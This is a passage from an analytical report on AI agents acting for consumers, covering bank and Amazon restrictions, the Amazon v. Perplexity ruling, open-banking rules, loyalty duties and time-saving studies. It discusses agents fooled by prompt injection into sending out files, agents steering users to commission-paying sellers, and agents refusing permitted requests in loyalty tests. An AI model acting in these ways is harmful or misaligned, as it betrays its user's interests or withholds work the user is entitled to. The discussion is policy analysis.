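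Losses from attacks are harder to estimate than losses from mistakes. The simple calculation of when delegation is worthwhile assumes a fixed chance of loss each month. That is reasonable for mistakes, which a provider can count over thousands of tasks. But attackers choose when to act and repeat whatever works, so losses in a quiet year may be a very poor guide to losses in the next.

### Human assistants can be fooled too

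One objection to this caution is that people have always hired assistants who might fall for a scam, so software shouldn't be held to a higher standard. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) makes the best version of this argument. It compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will deceive the worker, so the company caps refunds instead of relying on perfect judgement. OpenAI recommends giving an agent the controls that a person in the same job would have. It also expects a maximally intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a person.

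Schneier and Raghavan judged in January 2026 that models were still far more gullible than people. They argue that a restaurant worker can sense when a request is off and ask the boss, while a model tends to carry on. They concede that people get fooled too, citing a caller who posed as a police officer and persuaded restaurant managers to strip-search employees. Stronger models may have narrowed the gap since then.

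The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects that companies can train people to spot scams, whereas prompt injection requires a technical fix from OpenAI. This seems only partly right, since OpenAI also trains its models against new attacks, and trained people still fall for scams. Comparing prompt injection to a scam is fair for a single attempt to deceive a single assistant, but less so once speed and scale are considered.

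A deceived human assistant might forward one file before a colleague interrupts with a question, while a deceived agent could send hundreds before the user next looks at their phone. Approval steps help if they cover the action, but the user can't take back information the agent has already sent.

Scale is less clearly a difference, because scammers already email millions of people. But many people never open those emails, while an agent may read every message that arrives. Attackers can also keep trying, and Willison regards a filter that catches 95% of attacks as a failure by web security standards. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeded. Real attempts aren't independent, so the figure is only a rough guide. A human assistant would probably become suspicious after a few odd messages, but an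 agent that starts each job with no memory of earlier ones might not.

The biggest difference between agents and human assistants is that many agents share one model. An attack that works on one agent therefore has a good chance of working on many, although their responses vary and they have different tools and records. Human assistants differ more in their habits and suspicions, so a trick that fools one will fail on many others.

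Sharing a model also lets a developer repair many agents faster than anyone could retrain as many human assistants. After OpenAI found a new type of attack in its own testing, it gave every user of its Atlas browser a model trained to resist that attack.

Still, a shared weakness can cause many users to lose money at the same time. Suppose a million users each have a 0.1% chance per month of losing $5,000. If the losses are independent, about 1,000 people lose money each month, and the total stays fairly steady at around $5 million. If all the agents fail together, in one month out of a thousand on average, the expected loss is still $5 million a month, but the loss in the bad month is $5 billion. Actual losses would fall somewhere between these two cases. Each user faces the same odds in both, but a bank or insurer covering the losses could budget for the steady total and might not survive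 the bad month.

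## The dispute over whether banks and websites may refuse a customer's agent

Banks can try to keep customers' agents out before learning what losses the agents might cause. In October 2026 JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Citigroup announced limits on outside agents. Amazon had blocked Meta's Muse from its shop a month earlier. Most of the agents these companies turned away probably had the customer's permission, so the dispute is over whether that permission is enough.

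### What the banks detected

In *Scoop*, a report for the news site Axios, Mills (2026) writes that large American banks have found outside AI agents operating in customers' accounts without authorisation. The report names Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo among the banks trying to contain the risk. It also says that some banks know of unauthorised access, but does not identify those banks.

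"Unauthorised" mostly means that the bank hadn't agreed. Usually, the customer had given the agent a username and password, which most banks' rules forbid. In other cases, agents contacted bank call centres or appeared to do things their users hadn't asked for. The banks' evidence that agents acted unasked is weak, because many banks can't tell whether a user directed an agent's actions. The customer may have requested a transfer that looks independent to the bank.

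Nearly all of this comes from unnamed people. The report gives no number of affected accounts, names no agent product and describes no customer who lost money. One unnamed bank official expressed grave concerns about what agents could do to customers' finances. On the record, a spokesperson for Chase, JPMorgan's consumer bank, said only that customers shouldn't give their login details to anyone. Unnamed sources also said Morgan Stanley had begun blocking agents. The bank said it had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", but both statements could be true if it was blocking agents as a precaution or blocking agents it didn't consider rogue.

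The banks' public statements are firmer evidence. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) summarises the Financial Times report that Axios drew on. JPMorgan had also warned consumers about relying on agents, in a statement covered by the trade newspaper American Banker.

| Bank | Limit on outside agents | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | No access to client accounts while the bank builds its own protective tools | "Rogue agents", possibly in the thousands |
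| Bank of America | Limited access to deposits, and a person should approve money leaving an account | Nobody has settled who is liable for payments an agent authorises |
| Citigroup | No logging in and no transactions on its digital platforms | Protecting accounts and information |
| Morgan Stanley | Has begun blocking agents, according to unnamed sources | None given publicly |

Mills reports that most banks allow read-only access or are moving towards it. They already give it to budgeting programs such as Quicken. Citigroup's customers, for example, can let certain open-banking providers, which pass on account data with the customer's consent, see limited information. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) describes the banks' position as letting outside agents see accounts but not move money on their own.

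### Why account providers want to know who is acting

A bank can't tell from a password who typed it. An agent that signs in from a data centre uses the right password on an unfamiliar computer and may click faster than a person would. A thief who has bought stolen passwords and automated the logins looks much the same. If the bank lets both in, it gives up some of its best signs of fraud, which also makes customers who have never used an agent less safe.

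Brian Moynihan, Bank of America's chief executive, wants to avoid complaints from customers who say that an agent moved money out of their account and that they don't know why or where it went, according to *美银、花旗出手，限制AI Agent* (2026) on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). The bank may then have to decide on a refund without being able to see what the customer told the agent.

People have long been able to choose someone to help with their money, and banks have formal arrangements for this. A daughter who pays her father's bills can use a power of attorney or become a joint holder of the account, and the bank then knows who she is and what she may do. Many banks would not let her sign in as her father. The banks can therefore say that they accept helpers and object only to those who pretend to be the customer. So far, though, they have offered AI agents no equivalent way to identify themselves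 and make payments.

Amazon makes a similar argument about shops. Its spokesperson told Bloomberg that outside apps should "operate openly" and respect a business's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon complained that Meta's agent, Muse, didn't identify itself while browsing and seemed to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that Muse has "no visibility into people's passwords". Both statements could be true, because Meta stores the credentials where the agent can't read them.

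The comparison with delivery apps is imperfect because a delivery app takes orders under its own name and lists the restaurant's food in its own shop, while Muse uses the customer's existing Amazon account to buy what Amazon already sells. For the customer, using Muse is closer to asking a friend to place the order.

### Why users and rival companies suspect a pretext

The AI company Perplexity, whose shopping agent Amazon tried to ban before Muse existed, took the customer's side in a post quoted by Payments Dive, writing that Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor". On this view, an agent only does what the customer could already do, such as see the account and spend the money. If a business can choose which agents its customers use, it can pick ones that favour its own interests.

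Both Amazon and the banks have commercial reasons to want that choice. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported that Perplexity accused Amazon of caring more about ads, sponsored results and upselling than about making shopping easy. Amazon also has its own agents. When the dispute began, it was testing Buy For Me, which buys products from other companies' websites without the shopper leaving Amazon's app, according to PPC Land. Amazon objects to Muse partly because it bypasses the personalised parts of Amazon's pages. Amazon says this harms shoppers by showing them products that ignore their history, but a shopper who used an agent to avoid sponsored results might consider it the main benefit.

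Banks may be tempted to refuse agents because they benefit from cheap deposits. US checking accounts pay 0.1% on average, while an agent could move spare cash to accounts paying between 3.3% and 5%. On $10,000, a customer would earn $330 to $500 a year instead of $10. According to a report by Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment company Apollo, which Albu cites, JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, and paying 3% on them would cost about $47 billion a year, close to half of the banks' combined annual earnings.

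That is an upper limit because it assumes that every dollar starts earning interest, and many customers would leave enough in their checking accounts to pay their bills. But the banks themselves have told regulators that agents could move idle deposits into products that pay more. Regulators privately welcomed the restrictions, though that doesn't establish the banks' motive. Slok also warned that banks use these cheap deposits to fund loans, so losing many of them could become a problem for the whole financial system.

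A bank can have both a real security problem and a commercial motive for refusing agents. Its treatment of safer kinds of access would be better evidence of its motives than its press statements. Suppose an agent identifies itself, reads the balance and prepares a transfer to the customer's savings account at a rival bank, and the customer approves the transfer in the first bank's own app. That would meet Moynihan's demand that a person authorise the payment. A bank that still refused, or that let its own agent do what it forbade others to do, would have trouble justifying the refusal as fraud prevention. The evidence so far is mixed. JPMorgan is keeping outside agents away while it builds its own tools, and Bank of America is working with agent providers on ways to trace payments.

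### Amazon v. Perplexity

The main American court case is about whether a website can use anti-hacking law to keep agents out. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks it to find something on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Only the browser on the user's own computer communicates with Amazon.

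Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's agents weren't welcome, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025, arguing in its complaint that a trespass is still unlawful if it "involves code rather than a lockpick" (quoted in Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool*, 2025).

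The claims rested on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law from 1986, and a similar California law. To win under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity:

1. intentionally accessed a computer,
2. did so without authorisation or beyond what it was authorised to do,
3. obtained information by doing so, and
4. caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

On March 9, 2026, a district court in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while a case continues. The judge thought Amazon would probably win because it hadn't authorised the access, regardless of what its customers had permitted, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Eight days later the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the ban.

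The appeal judges heard arguments in June. Judge Eric Tung suggested that the facts could be seen as the user "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, Stockopedia reported. On that view, the second element would matter most, and the court would have to decide whether a customer can lend a key that Amazon issued.

The court avoided that question by deciding the case on the first element. On August 4 it lifted the injunction, holding that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers at all. The law punishes "whoever" gains access, and the court read this to mean a person. It considered the Assistant a tool, however advanced, and held that the user is the one who accesses Amazon. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the judges relied partly on a brief in which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla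 and others explained that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

Earlier cases favoured different sides. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit held Power Ventures liable for causing messages to be sent through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. That decision was mostly about authorisation, and the court simply assumed that Power Ventures had gained access. In 2022 a lower court sided with BrandTotal, whose browser extension collected data that Facebook had already sent to the user's computer. The Assistant did more than BrandTotal's extension, but in both cases the developer's servers did not contact the website directly.

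The judges also worried that a broad reading of the law, which carries criminal penalties, could make criminals of people who use an AI browser against a website's wishes. They wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On September 10 the court refused Amazon's request to reconsider.

### What the ruling leaves open

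The ruling limits only what Amazon can sue for under the anti-hacking laws and doesn't oblige Amazon to let any agent in. The court said in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Websites can also block agents by technical means, as Amazon did to Muse on September 20. Shoppers who sent Muse to the site saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had agreed to.

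A website can use contract law to stop automated access even when that access isn't hacking. Ropes & Gray cites the case of hiQ, a data company that won a ruling that collecting public pages from LinkedIn wasn't hacking. A lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction, both against hiQ.

If the user is the one who accesses the site, the user may also be the one who breaks the contract. Eric Goldman, a law professor commenting on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, warns that if websites can put up contractual barriers whenever they like, people risk breaking agreements during ordinary browsing. But he also notes that Amazon had stated its wishes clearly, and that sites need some power to turn visitors away to fend off attacks. He expects sites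 to claim more of that power than they need.

Comet runs on the user's computer, while Muse and dots run in the cloud, so when Muse opens a shop's page, the request comes from a machine that Meta provides. Ropes & Gray warn that an agent that contacts a website's servers directly might get a different result in court. Meta could answer that each user has their own virtual machine and is effectively renting a browser. The Ninth Circuit said expressly that it was not creating a new legal regime for agents, so a court would have to decide the question of cloud agents separately.

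The case has gone back to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21. Constantin reports that the complaint relies on contract law rather than hacking law, and that it accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers. If the accusation is about whether those servers contacted Amazon, it could cast doubt on the fact that the appeal ruling depended on.

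### What happened with budgeting apps

Banks had a similar dispute over budgeting services such as Mint, which launched in 2007 and showed people all their accounts in one place. These services, or the data companies behind them, asked for customers' bank passwords, signed in as the customers and copied the figures from the pages, a practice called screen scraping. Banks complained that it put passwords at risk and overloaded their websites, and in 2015 several large American banks slowed or cut off some of this traffic. The services' makers suspected that the banks wanted to hold on to their customers.

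Both sides eventually compromised. In 2017 JPMorgan agreed to supply data to Intuit, then the owner of Mint, through a dedicated interface. Other banks followed, and an industry group formed in 2018 to develop a common standard. With these interfaces, the customer chooses which accounts to share, the app receives a limited token instead of the password, and the bank knows which company is requesting the data.

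This history suggests that banks and agent providers could agree on something better than shared passwords or a ban. It also suggests that banks can have real security concerns and commercial motives at the same time. Open Banker's *Who Does the Agent Work For?* says banks had reason to fear losing contact with customers, because they had already lost much of it in payments to companies such as PayPal.

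The comparison with budgeting apps works well for read-only access and poorly for payments. If a budgeting app misreads a balance, it shows a wrong number that the customer can correct, but an agent that misreads an invoice may send money to a stranger, and the customer may not get it back. A bank that gives an app read-only access mainly needs to know which company is asking and which accounts the customer has shared. Before a payment, it also needs to know whether the customer wanted to send this amount to this recipient, and a general permission given months earlier doesn't show that. Budgeting apps also got their data through a small number of companies that banks could sign contracts with, whereas anyone can run an OpenClaw agent at home without such a company being involved.

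### The American right to share bank data

The budgeting dispute also led to legislation. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, requires banks to give consumers their account information on request. The act's definition of a consumer includes "an agent, trustee, or representative acting on behalf of an individual".

In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, issued a rule to put this into practice. An outside company could obtain a customer's data if it explained what it would collect, got the customer's signed consent and promised to take only what its service reasonably needed. Consent lasted up to a year. Banks had to provide an interface free of charge and could refuse a company only on reasonable grounds, such as security.

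Banks sued immediately. In 2025, under new leadership, the bureau decided to reconsider the rule, and that October a federal court in Kentucky barred it from enforcing the rule until it finished its review. The bureau reopened the question of fees and asked who counts as a representative, including whether the term should cover only those with a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put the customer's interests first. A year later, Albu reports, officials still thought the law might need to clarify how customers authorise autonomous systems to transact for them.

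The word "agent" in the act doesn't settle whether Muse qualifies. In law, an agent is a person or company with power to act for someone else. A program probably isn't one, especially if other courts follow the Ninth Circuit in treating such programs as tools. The company running the program has a better claim, since under the 2024 rule it could become an authorised third party, as a budgeting service can. If the bureau required a fiduciary duty, many agent providers might not qualify.

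Agent providers may therefore want to describe themselves differently in different disputes. A company that Amazon sues for hacking has a stronger case if it calls itself the maker of a tool that the customer operates, while a company seeking bank data has a stronger case if it calls itself the customer's representative. The two laws use different words, so both descriptions could succeed, but a company that accepts the role of representative would probably take on more duties.

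Even if the rule came into force unchanged, it wouldn't give an agent the right to make payments. It covers information, including the account details needed to set up a payment, but doesn't require a bank to carry out an agent's instructions. The banks' read-only policies are therefore closer to section 1033 than their critics might expect, provided agents can get the data.

### Licensed access in Europe and Britain

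The European Union went further in its second Payment Services Directive, which took effect in 2018, and Britain kept similar rules after leaving the EU. The rules recognise account information services, which read account data, and payment initiation services, which can ask the bank to make a payment. Both need a regulator's approval and must carry insurance, but the requirements are stricter for companies that initiate payments.

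In return, a bank can't insist on a contract before dealing with licensed providers. It may refuse them access only for justified reasons, backed by evidence, that relate to unauthorised or fraudulent access, and it must report the refusal to the regulator. Under these rules, JPMorgan could turn away an unlicensed program using a customer's password, but not every licensed provider on the ground that some agents might misbehave.

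The outside company has to identify itself to the bank, and the customer usually has to confirm a payment with two kinds of proof, such as a phone and a fingerprint. For online payments, the confirmation applies to a particular amount and recipient. An agent provider with a licence or a licensed partner could therefore prepare a payment but couldn't normally complete it until the user confirmed it. The rules cover only payment accounts, so they wouldn't give Muse access to Amazon's shop.

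Britain has an exception that is directly relevant to the American argument about deposits. Its competition regulator required the largest banks to support "sweeping", in which a licensed company automatically moves money between a customer's own accounts. The customer approves the arrangement once and sets limits on each payment and on the total over a period. Within those limits, the company can move spare cash into a higher-interest savings account without asking again. The bank can't charge the company for this access.

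## The case for a duty of loyalty: whose interests the agent serves

A company that moves a customer's spare cash into savings may also recommend which savings account to open. Suppose one bank pays 4.5% interest, while another pays 4% and gives the company a commission for each new saver. If the company recommends the second bank, a customer who deposits £10,000 there earns £50 a year less and may never find out.

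Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The principal wants something done, and the agent, in this older sense, is whoever does it for them. The agent may gain from something the principal doesn't want, and the principal often can't tell, because people hire agents who know more than they do or have more time. Paying for results helps only partly. An estate agent on a 2% commission earns only $200 more by raising a home's sale price by $10,000, so they may prefer a quick sale to a higher price.

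*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) applies the idea to software, calling it the "agentic loyalty problem". A user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $450 and $425 but chooses the more expensive one because the agent's company has a deal with that seller. If the deal pays 5%, the company earns $22.50 and the user loses $25. The user would have been better off paying the company $22.50 for an honest answer, but doesn't know the cheaper offer existed.

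Shoppers expect a salesperson to favour the shop. They may be less guarded with an agent that works for them all day, and if it has read their email, it knows far more than a salesperson does about what they would accept.

### How agents earn money

Each way of funding an agent gives its provider a different reason to depart from the user's wishes.

| Source of income | What makes the provider more money | What the user may lose |
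|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | Keeping subscribers while spending less on computing | A thorough search, or an easy way to leave |
| Commissions | More and larger purchases, especially from sellers that pay well | Good offers from sellers that pay nothing |
| Advertising | Users' attention and information about them | Privacy and neutral suggestions |
| Own products and preferred partners | Sales that stay within the group | Better offers elsewhere |

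A commission does less damage if every seller pays the same rate. At 3% from everyone, the provider in the example would earn $13.50 on the $450 offer and $12.75 on the $425 one, so it would gain only 75 cents by steering the user to the more expensive offer. The provider would still earn more if the user bought more.

Amazon has several of these incentives. In May 2026 it merged its Buy for Me feature into Alexa for Shopping, an agent that recommends and buys products using the customer's shopping history, preferences and audio data. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), states that Amazon doesn't tell customers how the agent weighs its own products against alternatives, or whether advertising deals affect the results. The brief shows that Amazon has a motive to steer customers, but doesn't document a case of the agent doing so.

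### Meta's commissions and OpenAI's subscriptions

Meta plans to fund Muse largely through shopping. On an earnings call on October 21, 2026, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta would charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. Most people would stay on the free tier. When an analyst asked whether Meta would build a large audience before trying to make money, as it usually does, Zuckerberg said it would "work on monetization somewhat sooner on this than our normal playbook" (Sunny K S, *Meta's Muse AI*). He cited the cost of computing and the amount of shopping already under way.

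*Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people had set up Muse and a quarter of them used it daily. Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200. Zuckerberg said Meta already earns several hundred dollars a year from each American user of its apps, and he expects Muse to earn more than that over time.

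To earn $300 a year from one user at a 3% fee, Meta would need that person to spend $10,000 through Muse, or 50 purchases of $200. At 10%, 15 such purchases would be enough, but sellers would have more reason to raise their prices. Subscriptions and paid tools for businesses could bring in some of the $300 instead.

Meta has also promised to keep Muse separate from its main business, advertising. It says Muse doesn't share a person's conversations, or the data on their virtual machine, with its advertising systems. Muse also has no ads, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). By contrast, from December 16, 2025, Meta used people's conversations with its earlier chatbot, Meta AI, to personalise their ads on Facebook and Instagram. Users couldn't opt out, according to Fortune's *Meta to use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads* (2025),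 which reported the change when Meta announced it. The policy left out Britain, South Korea and the European Union, at least at first.

At Muse's launch, Constantin pointed out that the new promise was a policy and wasn't built into the system. Meta could therefore change it. Meta planned a confidential version for later in 2026 that would encrypt the user's data with a key only the user holds, so Meta couldn't read it. Encryption would protect privacy, but it wouldn't remove the incentive to steer users, because an agent can favour a seller that pays a fee without sharing any of the conversation with the advertising department.

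OpenAI charges users for dots, at least for now. Sam Altman told reporters at the launch to expect a mass-market product for billions of people someday, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). A subscription makes the user the customer, but the company can still charge sellers too. When OpenAI launched a feature for buying things inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it said shops would pay a small fee on each completed sale.

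### Proposals for a legal duty

Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, is working with Stanford on agents that are loyal by design. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents* describes the risk behind the project, that companies may optimise agents for sellers, platforms or hidden incentives. In *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents*, Greenwood imagines Bob, who asks an agent for the best dishwasher for his needs and budget. A loyal agent would put Bob's stated interests first and compare dishwashers on the criteria he cares about.

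Some supporters of a duty of loyalty hope customers will reward loyal agents even without a new law. In *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents*, Consumer Reports says it has discussed how to create this market pressure with the GliaNet Alliance, which has a pledge for companies willing to act as fiduciaries. But customers can't easily reward loyalty if they can't see it, and a disloyal company could advertise itself as loyal.

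A fiduciary duty would make loyalty compulsory. Lawyers already owe one to their clients, and a human agent who chose the $450 offer for the sake of a side deal would have broken it. Software has no assets to pay damages, so the duty would have to fall on the agent's provider. American courts are unlikely to impose it there, Genasci Smith and colleagues argue, because agency law requires the client to control the agent's actions directly. They want Congress to pass a law under which the companies that build and run agents would have to:

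1. disclose referral fees, revenue sharing and other deals that could influence the agent;
2. keep the agent from steering users to the company's own products or partners in ways that materially harm them;
3. use the data that the agent collects only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else;
4. get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions, for example in financial services.

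Muse and dots already ask before a purchase. The rule on data would require more of Meta, which lets people opt out of having their interactions train its models but doesn't say it asks them first.

According to the brief, disclosure alone wouldn't be enough, because users may never see the options the agent rejected. Private lawsuits wouldn't help much either. If an agent with 10 million users cost each of them $25 a year, the total would be $250 million, but few users would notice and none would have a claim worth a lawyer's fee. A regulator could act on behalf of all the users.

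The proposed duty would apply only within the task that the user delegated, and it would start in sectors such as healthcare and finance, which already have fiduciary duties. An agent that overpaid for a household appliance might therefore fall outside it for years. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act of June 2026, still a discussion draft in August, would be broader. Agent providers would register with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and the law would forbid agents to benefit their providers at users' expense.

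### What British consumer law already requires

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) relies on general consumer law instead. The CMA considers it likely to be unlawful already for an agent to mislead, pressure or steer people in ways that harm their economic interests. Its *Agentic AI and consumers* (March 2026) warned that an agent might not be a "faithful servant", and that detailed personalisation could make steering harder to notice.

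The CMA's guidance *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), published the same day, makes a business as responsible for its AI agent as for an employee. In one example, a business whose agent finds the cheapest deals should clearly disclose how much of the market the agent has searched, how it ranks the results and any links with suppliers. A company that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

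These rules require less than full loyalty. An agent that is free to use might well satisfy the guidance if it clearly tells users that it searches only shops that pay a commission. A person with a fiduciary duty would probably have to search other shops too, or decline the job.

The CMA applied this approach to Muse before its British launch. Meta had told the regulator about its plans some weeks earlier and, after discussions, changed its terms and conditions to make them fairer to consumers. The CMA (2026) announced the changes on launch day but did not say which terms they affected. It said suppliers of agents "will always have far more information than their customers" about how the products work and where they fail, so suppliers must identify the risks and act on them. It also promised to keep reviewing how Muse works in practice. The CMA is working with the regulators for data protection,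 finance and communications, and the four wrote to ministers about personal agents on November 16.

Competition law could also apply if one agent became dominant. *AI and Consumer Markets*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, lists favouring a company's own services and restricting rival agents among the practices that could break British rules.

### Objections to a duty of loyalty

Loyalty is hard to test. The Loyal Agents project has built an evaluation with 47 scenarios, but its *Loyal Agent Evals* cautions that the pass rates describe those scenarios and aren't broad evidence about agents. The scenarios were hand-picked, the project tested a stand-in instead of one of its own prototypes, and it hasn't yet measured how much the scores vary between runs of the language model that grades the answers.

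Steering may be easier to test for than loyalty in general. A regulator could give an agent the same request and the same offers many times and change only which seller pays a commission. If the agent tended to favor whichever seller was paying, the provider would have to explain why. Researchers already use similar methods to study biased choices. The regulator would need access to the provider's commercial terms, though, and a company might behave better when it suspected a test.

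Users also want things that conflict. Someone who is trying to save money may ask an agent to buy concert tickets or top up a betting account. In Greenwood's version, a loyal agent follows the user's stated interests, while Genasci Smith and colleagues write of best interests within the task. These standards may conflict, and an agent that overrules its user too readily serves them poorly. In the Loyal Agents tests, the model sometimes refused requests that were within its authority, citing doubts about authorisation that the scenario didn't justify. A law that punished disloyalty but not excessive caution could make such refusals more common.

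The objection that matters most for people on low incomes is that commissions pay for free access. A $20 monthly subscription costs $240 a year. Steering by a free agent would have to raise prices by 8% to cost that much to someone who spends $3,000 a year through it, and by 48% for someone who spends $500. A free but somewhat biased agent may therefore be the better deal for people who buy little.

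A duty of loyalty can allow commissions. The Stanford proposal would permit them if the provider disclosed them and they didn't lead to harmful steering. Charging every seller the same fee would fit those terms fairly well, but an agent that considered every seller would sometimes choose one that had refused to pay, and the provider would have to accept earning nothing on that sale.

### Whether users can leave

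The threat of losing customers gives a provider some reason to be loyal, whatever the law requires, but it weakens as an agent collects information about its user. After a year, Muse may have recorded which friends are vegetarian and which flights its user hates, and the user would have to teach a rival agent all this again. If teaching a new agent and reconnecting accounts took 5 hours, a user who valued an hour at $30 would switch only if they expected at least $150 of benefit. The old provider's disloyalty could therefore harm the user by up to roughly $150 without driving them away.

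The CMA worries that people won't be able to move their data, preferences or agent "memory" out of a closed system. Moving the memory needn't be hard, since a language model can read another agent's notes as plain text. In October 2025 Anthropic began letting people paste another assistant's memory of them into Claude, and export Claude's memory. European and British data protection law also gives people a right to receive the data they have provided in machine-readable form, but this generally doesn't cover what a company has inferred about them, such as how much they are willing to pay. A transferred memory might also contain mistakes, or hostile instructions that the old agent had saved.

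Connected accounts are harder to move because the user has to grant the new agent permission for each service. Passwords are easier to move if the user keeps them with an independent company such as 1Password, which Meta has promised Muse will support. If a shop has built a connection only for Muse, the user can't move it unless the shop agrees to support the new agent too.

For this reason the CMA wants open technical standards as well as portable data. Meta is working with Shopify and Walmart on the Personal Agent Protocol, a standard for secure dealings between customers' agents and businesses' agents. If rivals can use the protocol on equal terms, people could leave Muse without losing access to the shops it deals with, but if Meta controls who may join, the protocol could make leaving harder.

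## Whether delegation saves time and what it does to jobs

People may accept an agent that is hard to leave if it saves them enough time. The best evidence on time savings comes from *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which describes a randomised trial of a simpler product, Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Word and the video-meeting program Teams. It summarised messages and meetings and drafted text, but it didn't act for workers, who still sent their own emails.

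### The Copilot trial

Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms recruited 7,137 workers and gave a random half of them Copilot for six months. Microsoft's software recorded when the workers read emails, joined meetings and edited documents, but not what they wrote.

| What Microsoft recorded | Average before the trial | Change for everyone offered Copilot | Change for regular users |
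|---|---|---|---|
| Time on email | 11.7 hours a week | 1.3 hours less | 3.6 hours less |
| Email outside working hours | 2.2 hours a week | 0.3 hours less | 0.8 hours less |
| Email conversations answered | 13.6 a week | No clear change | No clear change |
| Time in Teams meetings | 5.2 hours a week | No clear change | No clear change |
| Start to finish of a document that colleagues also edited | 288 hours | 42 hours less | 73 hours less |
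| Start to finish of other documents | 158 hours | No clear change | No clear change |

Regular users, who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks, spent 31% less time on email while answering about as many conversations. To estimate their saving, the researchers took the 1.3 hours that access saved on average and attributed all of it to workers who became regular users because they had access. They did this because keen users might have been changing their habits anyway, which would distort a simple comparison with everyone else. The figures imply that the workers who became regular users because of access were about 36% of the group, and 1.3 divided by 0.36 is 3.6 hours. If occasional users also saved time, 3.6 hours is too high for regular users, but the average of 1.3 hours still holds.

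Workers used Copilot more in Teams than anywhere else, but their meetings did not get shorter. Dillon and colleagues think this is because people can reorganise their inbox alone but need others to agree before they change a meeting. The typical worker in the trial had only one close colleague with Copilot.

Three of the four authors work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, and the firms had volunteered as early adopters. Even so, use ranged from 6% of weeks in one firm to 75% in another. The trial also measured time but not quality, so it can't show whether the faster emails were any good.

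An agent could save more time than Copilot by sending replies and making bookings itself. But its user has to go back and check what it did, whereas Copilot's users checked each message as they sent it.

### What people ask agents to do

Early users of Perplexity's Comet browser mostly asked its agent to find, summarise and edit things. Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025), in *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, used software to classify every agent request that a sample of 100,000 users made between July and October 2025. Help with course exercises was the most common task and made up 9.4% of requests. Email made up 5.7%, investments and banking 2.3%, and calendars 0.9%.

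People rarely let the agent finish a transaction:

| Area | Share of all requests that involved searching | Share that involved acting |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 2.8% | 0.55% (sending) |
| Goods | 6.4% | Under 0.45% (buying) |
| Flights and other transport | 2.6% | 0.26% (booking) |
| Lodging | 1.7% | 0.10% (booking) |
| Stocks | 0.65% | 0.18% (buying or selling) |

Some of these users may not have trusted the agent with their money. Others may have enjoyed choosing a hotel, or found that the 2025 agent got stuck at checkout. The study didn't separate these reasons or measure time saved.

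The users weren't typical of the public. About 28% of those who tried the agent worked in digital technology, and use was much higher in richer countries. People who got access on the first day were 4% of Comet's users but made 19% of agent requests. The study left out business accounts, and 55% of the requests were for personal purposes.

Most figures from 2026 are about agents for work. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work. Its weekly users grew more than fivefold in the first half of the year. But in June, fewer than 1% of active users with personal accounts had used Codex in the past four weeks, compared with 17.3% of those with business accounts. All six authors are OpenAI employees or paid contractors.

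People use Anthropic's agent Cowork more like an office assistant. About half of its use is business administration and text-based tasks, according to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork's biggest use case is the mundane office work*. Collab365 Spaces' *Anthropic says most Claude Cowork use is business work not coding* (2026) gives examples such as reconciling spending and turning a folder of contracts into a list of renewal dates. Meta's figures for Muse count users and purchases, so they measure demand for the product but not the hours it saves.

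### An estimate for agents that act

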